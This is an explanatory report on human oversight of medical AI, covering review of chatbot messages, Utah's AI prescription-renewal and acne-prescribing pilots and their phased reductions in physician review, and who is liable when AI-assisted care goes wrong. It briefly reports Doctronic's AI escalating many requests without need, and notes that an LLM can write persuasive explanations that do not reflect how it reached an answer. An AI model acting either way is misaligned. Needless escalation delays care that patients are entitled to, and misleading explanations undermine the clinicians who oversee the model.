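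The test used the early 2026 version of the product, and OpenAI can change the model at any time, so 52% may not be the current error rate. The cases were also written to be difficult in places, so they don't show how often ordinary users get dangerous advice. But the errors were in the opposite direction from MIRA's, and are more dangerous because, like missed cases in screening, they can go unnoticed.

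Brodeur and colleagues conclude that patients shouldn't be relied on to catch such a mistake, citing earlier evidence that they can't always tell adequate medical advice from inadequate advice.

### Reviewing messages, plans or live conversations

A health service that wants a clinician involved can choose when the clinician reviews the AI's work. AMIE's two trials used review of each plan and live monitoring. For Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, a doctor must rate every reply within 15 minutes, can edit a reply or take over, and reads the whole conversation at the end.

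| What the clinician reviews | What this can catch | What it can miss | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message (Mo) | A wrong or dangerous reply, within minutes | Harm done before the doctor reads the reply | A doctor on call throughout the chat, then a final review |
| Each plan (guardrailed AMIE) | A wrong diagnosis or unsafe treatment, before the patient receives it | An emergency during the interview or the wait, and facts the AI never asked about | About 60% of a full text consultation |
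| The live chat (AMIE in Boston) | Distress, confusion or signs of an emergency, as they happen | Errors in a plan the supervisor doesn't see | The whole chat, plus a conversation afterwards |

Reviewing plans is the only one of the three that clearly saves time, and it saves less once follow-ups are included. Suppose a full text consultation takes a doctor 20 minutes and a review takes 12. For 100 patients, reviewing takes 1,200 minutes instead of 2,000, a saving of 40%. If the doctor rejects seven of the draft messages, about the rate in the simulated study, and has to consult those patients in full, the total rises to 1,340 minutes and the saving falls to 33%.

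The weakness of plan review is delay. A patient who reports crushing chest pain during an interview can't wait for a doctor to open the file that evening. Kabrel and colleagues want every mental health chatbot to detect signs of acute risk, give crisis information at once and alert a named clinician. The same rule would suit general medical interviews, but the urgency tests suggest that the threshold for an alert should be low and that someone other than the chatbot's maker should test the alerts.

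Alarms and summaries create work for whoever has to read them. Kabrel and colleagues warn that if this work falls to care coordinators, who are often badly paid and overstretched, the bottleneck only moves from one group of staff to another. Some systems pass on only the cases that need a person. According to Vedadi and colleagues, ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, sends the questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This keeps the workload down, but the nurse-midwives don't see the questions that the chatbot answers confidently and wrongly.

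Live monitoring makes most sense as a temporary stage, while a service finds out how often its AI says something dangerous. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than one chat in 1,000, the service would need about 3,000 monitored chats with no dangerous statements. At 20 minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of a physician's time. A large health system could spare that once, but it would have to consider repeating the monitoring whenever the company replaced the underlying model. The Boston study switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because the first model had become too slow.

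## Utah: AI that renews and writes prescriptions

The Boston physicians could watch every AMIE chat only because the study was small. Utah has signed contracts that set out how supervision of a medical AI can shrink as the number of patients grows. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions for common drugs through software made by Doctronic, a New York start-up. In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to patients not already taking them. In both pilots, physicians first check every prescription before it goes out, then check each one afterwards, and finally check only a sample.

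### How Utah sets a rule aside

Utah normally lets only licensed clinicians authorise a prescription. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend such a rule for one company through a "regulatory mitigation agreement". Utah Code defines this as an agreement that permits the use of AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with" it.

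According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, both the office and the agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must sign the agreement. The first term lasts at most 12 months, and the office can grant up to two extensions.

Doctronic's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, carries signatures from October 2025 despite its title. Its Schedule A lists what the division won't enforce:

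- It won't act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the AI renews a prescription within the contract's terms.
- It will treat the AI as meeting some telehealth rules, such as those on taking a history, if the AI follows the agreed procedure.
- It won't discipline a clinician who relied on the AI and did nothing except serve as the named prescriber, without dealing directly with the patient.

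The last exemption matters because every renewal carries a physician's name. The office's FAQ says the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with Schedule A. In the later phases, the named physician may never have seen the case, and the state has promised not to discipline them for that. The contract leaves patients' right to sue intact.

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. However, the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

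### One renewal, from photograph to pharmacy

Suppose the 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure lives in Utah and takes lisinopril, which is on Doctronic's list. Under Schedule B of the contract, her renewal would go like this:

1. The website tells her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and how to complain to the state. She has to acknowledge this before she can continue.
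2. An outside company verifies her identity. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the AI reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers.
3. Doctronic looks her up in Surescripts, a network of prescription records. If another doctor has changed her dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
4. The AI asks what she takes the drug for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and any blood tests she was due to have.
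5. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal is appropriate, it sends her pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it escalates to a physician.
6. The pharmacist can see that the order came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The woman can also ask for a physician at any point.

This is a more thorough check than some patients get when a busy doctor approves a renewal from a list. The AI would ask about other medicines, for example, and might learn that she takes ibuprofen for her knee.

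The system is weakest at checking blood tests. The contract has the AI ask whether the patient has completed the tests her drug requires, but describes no way for it to fetch the results. She may remember giving blood without knowing that her potassium was high. The state has since asked for better links to patients' records, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board.

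A failed identity check doesn't count as an escalation either. If the AI can't read a patient's label or match her name, it tells her it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. A patient with two tablets left would then have to find a doctor herself.

### The drugs on the list

Doctronic's AI can't start a patient on a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. It also can't renew ADHD medicines or injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Patients must see a clinician, in person or by video, after a limited number of renewals.

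Even so, the list attached to the contract has 192 entries, from vitamin D and allergy tablets to apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding. Renewing a blood thinner may be routine, but a mistake could put someone in hospital. The state later removed butalbital, a sedative used in some headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

### Three phases of shrinking review

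Schedule B reduces the physicians' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Role of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | In the loop |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone | On the loop |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | On the loop |

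The software would do the same work in each phase, but from phase 2 onwards it would count as AI alone. Phase 2 saves physicians little effort. It is meant to test how the system performs when nobody can stop a mistake in time, while someone still reviews every case afterwards.

Schedule B lists the agreement rate between physicians and the AI as a benchmark for moving to the next phase, but doesn't set a minimum rate. It originally counted the first 250 patients across all drugs, but the state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs. The office must still approve each move to phase 2.

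The change is an improvement. Under the old rule, the first phase could have ended for both allergy tablets and blood thinners after 240 people renewed the tablets and ten renewed the blood thinners. If the groups are the nine drug classes listed in the contract, physicians will now have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the AI renews drugs in all nine classes by itself.

### "Autonomous" in the headlines, supervised in practice

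Becker's Hospital Review reported in January 2026 that the AI was renewing prescriptions "without physician involvement", although the same article described physicians' review of the first 250 in each drug class. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* called it renewal "without human oversight". This wording is partly understandable, because the state's own launch announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), described the system as "autonomous AI" and the first to legally prescribe routine refills.

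About three months after the launch, a practitioner was still authorising every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from spring 2026. At that stage, the AI was replacing only whoever used to interview the patient and prepare the renewal. The office's October 2026 FAQ describes how a group of drugs can reach phase 2 but does not say that any has. It also says that continuing the pilot beyond its first year, which ended that month, requires a new decision.

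The data so far therefore come from supervised use. They can show how often physicians would have stopped the AI, but not how safe patients are when nobody can stop it.

### Five months of data

The state published results after five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports them as percentages, given below as counts per 1,000 requests.

| The AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
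|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | About 655 | About 65, where the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
| Escalate (280) | About 193 | About 87, where the physician thought the AI was overcautious |

If the AI had worked alone, about 65 of the 720 renewals (one in 11) would have gone to a pharmacy even though a physician would have held them back. Not all 65 patients would necessarily have been harmed, because a physician who asks for a potassium result usually finds that it is normal. In the earlier formula for whether review helps, some of the 65 count as errors that the physician caught and others as right answers that the physician delayed. To tell them apart, the state would need the missing test results.

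The state's other evidence suggests that most of the disagreements were minor. By spring 2026, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic analyzed the disagreements itself and rated their risk between none and "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users.

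The 87 unnecessary escalations probably made some patients wait longer for their tablets. The office calls this overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, and it is safer than failing to escalate requests that need a physician. Even with the unnecessary escalations, a physician would have had to see only 280 of the 1,000 requests if the AI had been allowed to handle the rest.

As with AMIE's interviews, the physicians could judge only the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement with it is a limited measure of safety. In a stricter test, a clinician would interview a random sample of the same patients without seeing the AI's notes, and the clinician's decisions would be compared with the AI's.

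### Why 91% replaced 99.2%

Doctronic had claimed a much higher figure when it applied to join the program. Its proposal cites a study of 500 remote urgent care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's co-founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, are among the study's authors.

The AI and the clinician chose the same leading diagnosis in only 81% of those cases. Both figures can be true because many minor illnesses have similar treatments. If one diagnoses a cold and the other bronchitis, both may still advise the patient to rest. A renewal decision is more specific, because the physician must decide whether this person should have another 90 days of this drug without a new blood test. The 91% agreement in Utah is the better guide to renewals because it comes from people who were asking for them.

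Even that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two physicians would agree. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, much of the 9% may be ordinary differences of opinion about when a patient needs another test. The comparison is reassuring about the AI's judgment, but two physicians reading the same incomplete summary could agree and both be wrong.

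### The medical board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April, asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that people who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

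Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and that a clinician then has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), it said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It added that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and that the board should have agreed on it in a public meeting.

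The state's main answer, that a physician approves every renewal, was a good reason not to suspend phase 1 in April, but it won't be once phase 2 begins. The board was objecting to a plan whose purpose is to remove that approval. The state would need a different argument for phase 3, based on what the first two phases had found.

The board's case also has a gap. The board describes what a physician should do at each renewal, but according to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is common in Utah, the AI's questions could catch problems that the present system misses. Neither side gave figures on how often ordinary renewals go wrong. Without them, there is no evidence for Oskowitz's claim to Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor" or for the assumption that it is more dangerous.

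The board did gain some influence through a working group that now discusses new proposals with the office. The state also began outside checks of Doctronic's data and asked for clearer terms on liability.

### Who answers, and for how much

Alan Smith, the board's chair, also worried about who would be liable for a bad refill, though he said he was speaking for himself, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). Michelle Mello, a health policy and law scholar at Stanford, raised the same problem in a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. TechTarget reports that she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients.

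The contract makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and requires it to protect the state's agencies from claims. It preserves every legal remedy that injured patients would otherwise have, but adds none, and there is no settled rule on what a patient must prove against an AI that renewed a prescription. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. This makes it more likely that there will be money to pay a successful claim, but doesn't improve a patient's chance of winning.

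The office has since set firmer terms in its FAQ. Companies in the pilots must carry insurance against harm from AI or set aside their own funds, and they can't use their terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm in general. These terms address part of Mello's criticism, but a court would still have to decide how to divide the blame between the company and the physician whose name is on the prescription.

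Mello's other concern was "scope creep". Once a health system has accepted an AI tool, its maker may be able to change it significantly without facing the same scrutiny again. John Whyte of the AMA feared a broader version, in which permission to renew prescriptions leads to permission for other medical decisions. Part of what he feared happened within the year, when Utah allowed an AI to start treatment. According to the state's slides, about 40 more proposals are awaiting evaluation. The slides also list Mello as a member of the group that advises the state on healthcare AI.

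### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla's software does more than Doctronic's because it has to diagnose a condition and choose a treatment. A patient scans their face with the app and enters their medical history. HealthDay (2026) reports that the AI scores the acne from clear to severe, considers the score alongside the patient's health details, and picks one of eight creams and gels. It can choose only from preapproved treatment plans.

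The system must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne, and it can't prescribe tablets. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour.

Physician review decreases faster than in Doctronic's pilot. According to HealthDay, a physician approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued. For the next 400 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions monthly. The state's FAQ describes a similar sequence but requires two physicians at the first stage, at least 95% agreement, and no failures of the built-in exclusions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports a second stage of 500 patients with daily reviews.

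Acne is a sensible place to start. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI policy office, told KPCW that the state chose it because it is common and comparatively low risk (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). The usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Patients can also see whether the treatment is working, so an error is less likely to stay hidden than a missed cancer on a mammogram. The main exception is a patient who doesn't know or doesn't say that she is pregnant, since the app has to rely on her answer.

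Cost is part of the appeal. HealthDay reports that the app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in earlier use, but that figure is the company's own, as is Doctronic's 99.2%.

Nolla met the medical board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. This addresses the board's complaint about Doctronic more directly than the state's letter did.

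### Legion and August AI

Legion Health has permission to use AI to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, but not for antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. The AI must hand the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. The Utah Department of Commerce says physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before renewal, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review after renewal.

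Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail both tests. Legion's drugs are fewer and more alike, so its decisions may be easier, but the gap also raises the question of how to interpret agreement. If careful physicians agree with each other only about nine times in ten, an AI as good as any of them could not reach 98%. A company could also reach 98% by using reviewers who approve nearly everything, but their review would have little value.

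Urgent cases also have to reach a clinician quickly enough. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that they should enter a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, but someone who tells the AI about suicidal thoughts on a Friday evening needs help much sooner.

August AI's pilot is closer to Doctronic's. It covers refills of non-controlled drugs for adults in stable health, and its system checks for interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The pilot had not started by early October.

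### What a clean record can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 of Doctronic's renewals and find no serious errors. As with the 100 AMIE chats, that result could be luck. If the AI's true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^250, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. Finding none therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.2%.

A rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. The true rate is probably much lower, but 250 cases are too few to show that. If the next 1,000 also have no serious errors, the upper limit falls to 0.24%, or 24 in 10,000. For Nolla, 100 cases without a serious error leave an upper limit of about 3%. That limit is easier to accept because the worst likely result is a sore face.

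This also shows why it helps to count each drug group separately. If only ten of the first 250 renewals were for blood thinners and all ten were fine, the true rate of serious errors for that group could still be as high as 26%.

The last phase has a different weakness, which is that a small sample can miss serious errors for months. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes two serious errors among them. A 10% sample would include at least one of those errors in only 19% of months. It would take about five months on average to find the first, and by then around ten patients would have received a prescription they should not have had. With a 5% sample, it would take about ten months.

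The real delay would be longer if the reviewing physician overlooked some of the errors in the sample.

Sampling can therefore reveal a recurring fault, but it protects few of the patients affected before someone finds it. As with mammograms, the state could concentrate reviews on riskier cases, such as people over 75 on blood thinners, and check renewals against later hospital admissions. The rules for Nolla require the company to report a severe reaction within 24 hours and return to full review by physicians. That is a strong safeguard if somebody connects the reaction to the prescription, but a hospital treating a patient for bleeding may not know that an AI renewed her tablets.

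### Agreement with doctors and results in patients

All the published figures on Doctronic measure whether physicians agreed with it. But the case for the pilot is that people run out of medicine because renewals are slow, and that faster renewals would keep them healthier. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, which has signed an agreement to test other AI tools, told KPCW that up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035. If he is right, delays could get worse. In spring 2026, however, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, support in several languages and more thorough histories.

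The small 2023 insulin trial cited in the *JAMA* essay shows what better evidence could look like. Its researchers randomly assigned patients to the AI or to usual care and measured how soon they reached their best dose, rather than whether doctors agreed with the AI. The comparison group shows what would have happened without the AI. The AI in the trial also changed doses, which Utah forbids Doctronic's AI to do.

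The trial was too small to rule out rare harms, so it could not replace the reviews in Utah, but a similar trial could complement them. Utah could randomly offer the AI service to half of the people who request a renewal, leave the other half with their usual clinic, and count the days each group goes without medicine. Pharmacy records already contain most of that information. For patients like the woman on lisinopril, the state could also compare blood pressure and potassium after six months to see whether quicker renewals had led to missed problems.

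## Law and liability: who answers when care goes wrong

Doctronic's contract with Utah protects the physician named on a renewal from discipline, but leaves the courts to decide who should compensate an injured patient. Courts in Utah and elsewhere have few precedents for this. The answer depends largely on what the AI and the clinician were each supposed to do, so the same mistake can lead to different defendants.

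### One missed bleed

Suppose a 62-year-old man goes to an emergency department with a headache after a fall. A CT scan shows a thin layer of blood around his brain, but the scan is reported as normal and he goes home. The next morning he collapses, and he survives with one side of his body paralysed.

| | Radiologist | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A radiologist reads the scan with AI marking suspicious areas** | Liable if a careful colleague would have seen the bleed | Liable for its employee's carelessness, and for its own in choosing or maintaining the software | Liable if the software was defective, but can argue that the radiologist had the final say |
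| **AI writes the report and a radiologist signs it** | As above, and open to blame for signing without a proper check | As above, and open to blame for allowing too little time | Can make the same argument, though less convincingly if it sold the product as a way to save reading time |
| **AI clears the scan alone** | Not involved | Liable if it used the software outside its instructions or ignored signs of failure | The main target |

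The emergency doctor who sent him home could also face a claim in all three cases if the patient's symptoms called for a second look regardless of the report's findings.

### Negligence and defective products

A claim against the radiologist would usually be for negligence. According to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a review based on Romanian practice, a patient has to prove harm, fault, and a clear causal link between them. A missed bleed does not by itself prove fault, because careful radiologists miss some too. The man also has to show that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome, for instance because surgeons could have drained the blood in time.

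Product liability claims target the maker. Under strict liability, the patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Makers of drugs and devices can often argue that they met their duty to warn by informing the doctor, the "learned intermediary". That defence suits software that advises a radiologist, but it is much weaker for AI alone, because no doctor stands between the software and the patient.

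In practice, claims have tended to be brought against clinicians. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, found that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable.

AI alone creates a further problem because software can make errors without being legally defective. Suppose its labelling accurately states that it detects 90% of bleeds, while radiologists detect 85%. Among 1,000 patients with bleeds, the software misses 100 and the radiologists miss 150. The patients the software misses may be unable to win a lawsuit, since no doctor was careless and the product worked as described. Some of the 150 could prove that their radiologist was careless. AI alone could therefore harm fewer people but leave more of them without compensation.

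The company that makes the eye-screening AI has promised to accept liability for the AI's performance. This could close the gap, but only if the promise covers missed cases even when the AI's error rate is no higher than the published one.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that people who work with automated systems can act like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it, rather than on the technology or its maker.

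The radiologist who signs AI reports could easily end up in this position. Suppose the hospital allows 20 seconds per scan, and at that speed a competent radiologist would catch 40% of the AI's errors. The radiologist will also have signed the reports containing the other 60%, although no colleague working under the same conditions would have caught those errors.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the same danger in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warning in their framework for human oversight that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. An overseer can intervene only if they understand when something is wrong and have enough control to change the result. A court could apply both conditions to the radiologist. If 20 seconds was too short to see the bleed, the hospital is the better defendant because it set the pace.

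Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In their example of AI that looks for bleeding on head CT scans, radiologists correct individual results, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for a decline in the AI's performance. Liability could be divided the same way. A radiologist who sees one scan at a time can't be expected to notice that the software began missing thin bleeds after an update, but the hospital and the developer can.

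The best reason to keep some liability on reviewers is that it encourages them to look carefully, which helps with errors they could catch. Holding them liable for errors they couldn't catch only gives hospitals and developers an easy way to avoid paying.

Doctors' organisations that insist on a physician reviewing every AI output are also accepting blame on their members' behalf. Radiologists are divided on who should be liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm caused by an AI system, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

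### Mock jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how ordinary people would judge a radiologist who used AI. The participants were 1,334 American adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. They read about a lawsuit over a missed brain bleed or chest abnormality and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned its error rate.

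Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, with the error rate of its all-clears | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed, but the radiologist did not | Almost 75% |

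The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Bernstein calls the extra blame for contradicting a correct AI an "AI penalty". When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the blame fell by much less than the penalty added, and the drop from 56% to 50% could easily be due to chance. This small effect fits Elish's argument fairly well. But the participants judged only the radiologist, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have divided the blame among the radiologist, the hospital and the developer.

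Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 18 of the bleeds and 98 healthy scans, so 84% of its flags are wrong. It clears 884 scans, 2 of which show a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses a flag from this system will usually be right, but a juror who hears only that the AI found the bleed cannot know that. Hospitals should therefore record how often their software's flags are false.

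Legal scholars used to worry that doctors would avoid unusual AI advice for fear of being sued. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and the patient was harmed. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the doctor's perceived liability, but rejecting advice to give non-standard care did not similarly reduce it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are harsher on doctors who reject AI advice. They also note that in some legal systems court-appointed experts, not jurors, determine liability.

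If doctors respond to this pressure, they will accept more of the AI's advice, both good and bad. In the example above, a radiologist who treated every flag as a bleed would avoid the AI penalty but send 98 healthy people for more tests.

A later experiment by the same research team found that the penalty was smaller when the radiologist read the scan twice, first without the AI and then with it. According to AJMC (2026), a news site on managed care, 74 of 140 participants (53%) sided with the patient after two readings, compared with 106 of 142 (75%) when the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that both experiments used the same hypothetical case.

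The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the patient was no better off in either. Reading a scan twice may help defend a lawsuit, but hospitals would need other evidence to call it safer. Real juries also hear experts from both sides and deliberate together, which could strengthen or weaken all these effects.

### The AMA's rule for developers

The AMA wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI's risks and prevent harm. The American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a draft resolution that reprints the association's existing policy, applies this principle in several ways:

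- Developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, carry suitable insurance, and put this in their agreements with users.
- If someone requires doctors to use an AI and this prevents them from reducing its risks, whoever imposed the requirement must take the liability.
- Doctors should not be liable for an AI's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety.

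The policy protects the AMA's members, but its main principle is sound. Making the developer pay for misdiagnoses gives it a reason to fix the fault in every hospital that uses the software, which a radiologist correcting one report cannot do. The policy would also give the man with the missed bleed someone to claim against if AI alone had cleared his scan.

However, it does not bind courts or companies, and its strictest rule covers only autonomous AI. A company could avoid that rule by having a doctor sign each report, however quickly, and the doctor would then again take the blame for the AI's errors.

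The AMA also says that medical decisions should, with few exceptions, have a "qualified human" in the loop, which it defines as a physician who could provide the same service without AI. A family doctor who can't read retinal photographs would not qualify to oversee the autonomous eye test, so the clinics that benefit most from that test would have to rely on the exceptions.

### The American test for advice

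In the United States, a product's regulation depends partly on whether a clinician can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for clinicians escapes FDA regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's notes or published guidelines.
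3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The software that looks for brain bleeds fails the first condition, even if a radiologist carefully reads every scan. An assistant like Penda's AI Consult might pass if it showed the reasons for its advice. Software that gives advice directly to patients fails the third condition.

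The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. The earlier version expected exempt software to offer a range of options. The agency now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Advice for time-critical decisions remains a problem under the guidance because the clinician may not have time to check it.

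The change is partly sensible, since inventing a second option where none exists doesn't help anyone. But a single answer is easier to accept without thinking. The test is whether a clinician could review the reasons, and many who could may not. Even when they do, explanations may not protect them from bad advice, as Jabbour's experiment suggested. An LLM can also write a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

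The fourth condition gives companies an incentive to describe their products as advice. This can be good for patients if companies explain the recommendations more clearly and doctors actually review them. But if a doctor is approving 200 recommendations an hour, the company avoids device rules while the doctor takes the legal risk.

### European rules on oversight and defective software

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats medical AI as high-risk, as Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balancing Innovation and Control*. Article 14 of the act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

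Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight suited to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it does not require a doctor to approve each result. AI could therefore clear CT scans alone if a competent team monitored it and could switch it off, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". The World Medical Association also calls for human oversight but is much stricter, demanding that a physician review every output.

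According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed these duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Those laws still apply in the meantime, and ChestLink and DERM received their certificates under them.

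Bignami and colleagues worry about the cost of compliance for small companies. They cite a European Commission study that put it at up to €29,277 a year for one AI system, plus €16,800 to €23,000 for certification. These sums are small beside the cost of a large clinical trial, but a start-up with several products would have to pay them for each one. Bignami and colleagues propose matching the amount of human oversight to the potential harm, which is close to what Article 14 already requires.

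The new Product Liability Directive takes effect sooner, and EU countries must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, which settles in the EU a question that has divided American courts. Makers are liable for defects without proof of carelessness, and they can remain responsible for faults introduced by updates they control. They cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person.

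The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the patient shows they are likely. This would help the man with the missed bleed, who could hardly work out on his own why the software cleared his scan.

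The software would still have to be defective, though, so he could find it hard to win a claim over software that misses one bleed in ten, exactly as its labelling states. Claims against his doctors would still follow national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### California and Illinois require a human

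In early 2026, legislators in 43 American states introduced more than 240 bills on health AI, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). California and Illinois had already passed laws that reserve certain decisions for people.

California's law, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A physician or another qualified professional has to make that decision. The ban doesn't cover approvals. An insurer loses money if its software wrongly approves a scan, but a patient may go without care if the software wrongly refuses one. Requiring a person only for refusals protects patients without slowing every request.

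Its weakness is that it sets no minimum time for the human decision, so an insurer could have software prepare hundreds of refusals for a physician to confirm in seconds. Regulators could look for this by checking how long physicians spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning AI therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but AI may not conduct therapy with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself. A professional must review and approve any treatment plan it produces. California lets AI do most of the work as long as a person makes the refusal, whereas Illinois requires a person to conduct the therapeutic conversation. An AI therapist would therefore be illegal in Illinois even if a clinician monitored it live.

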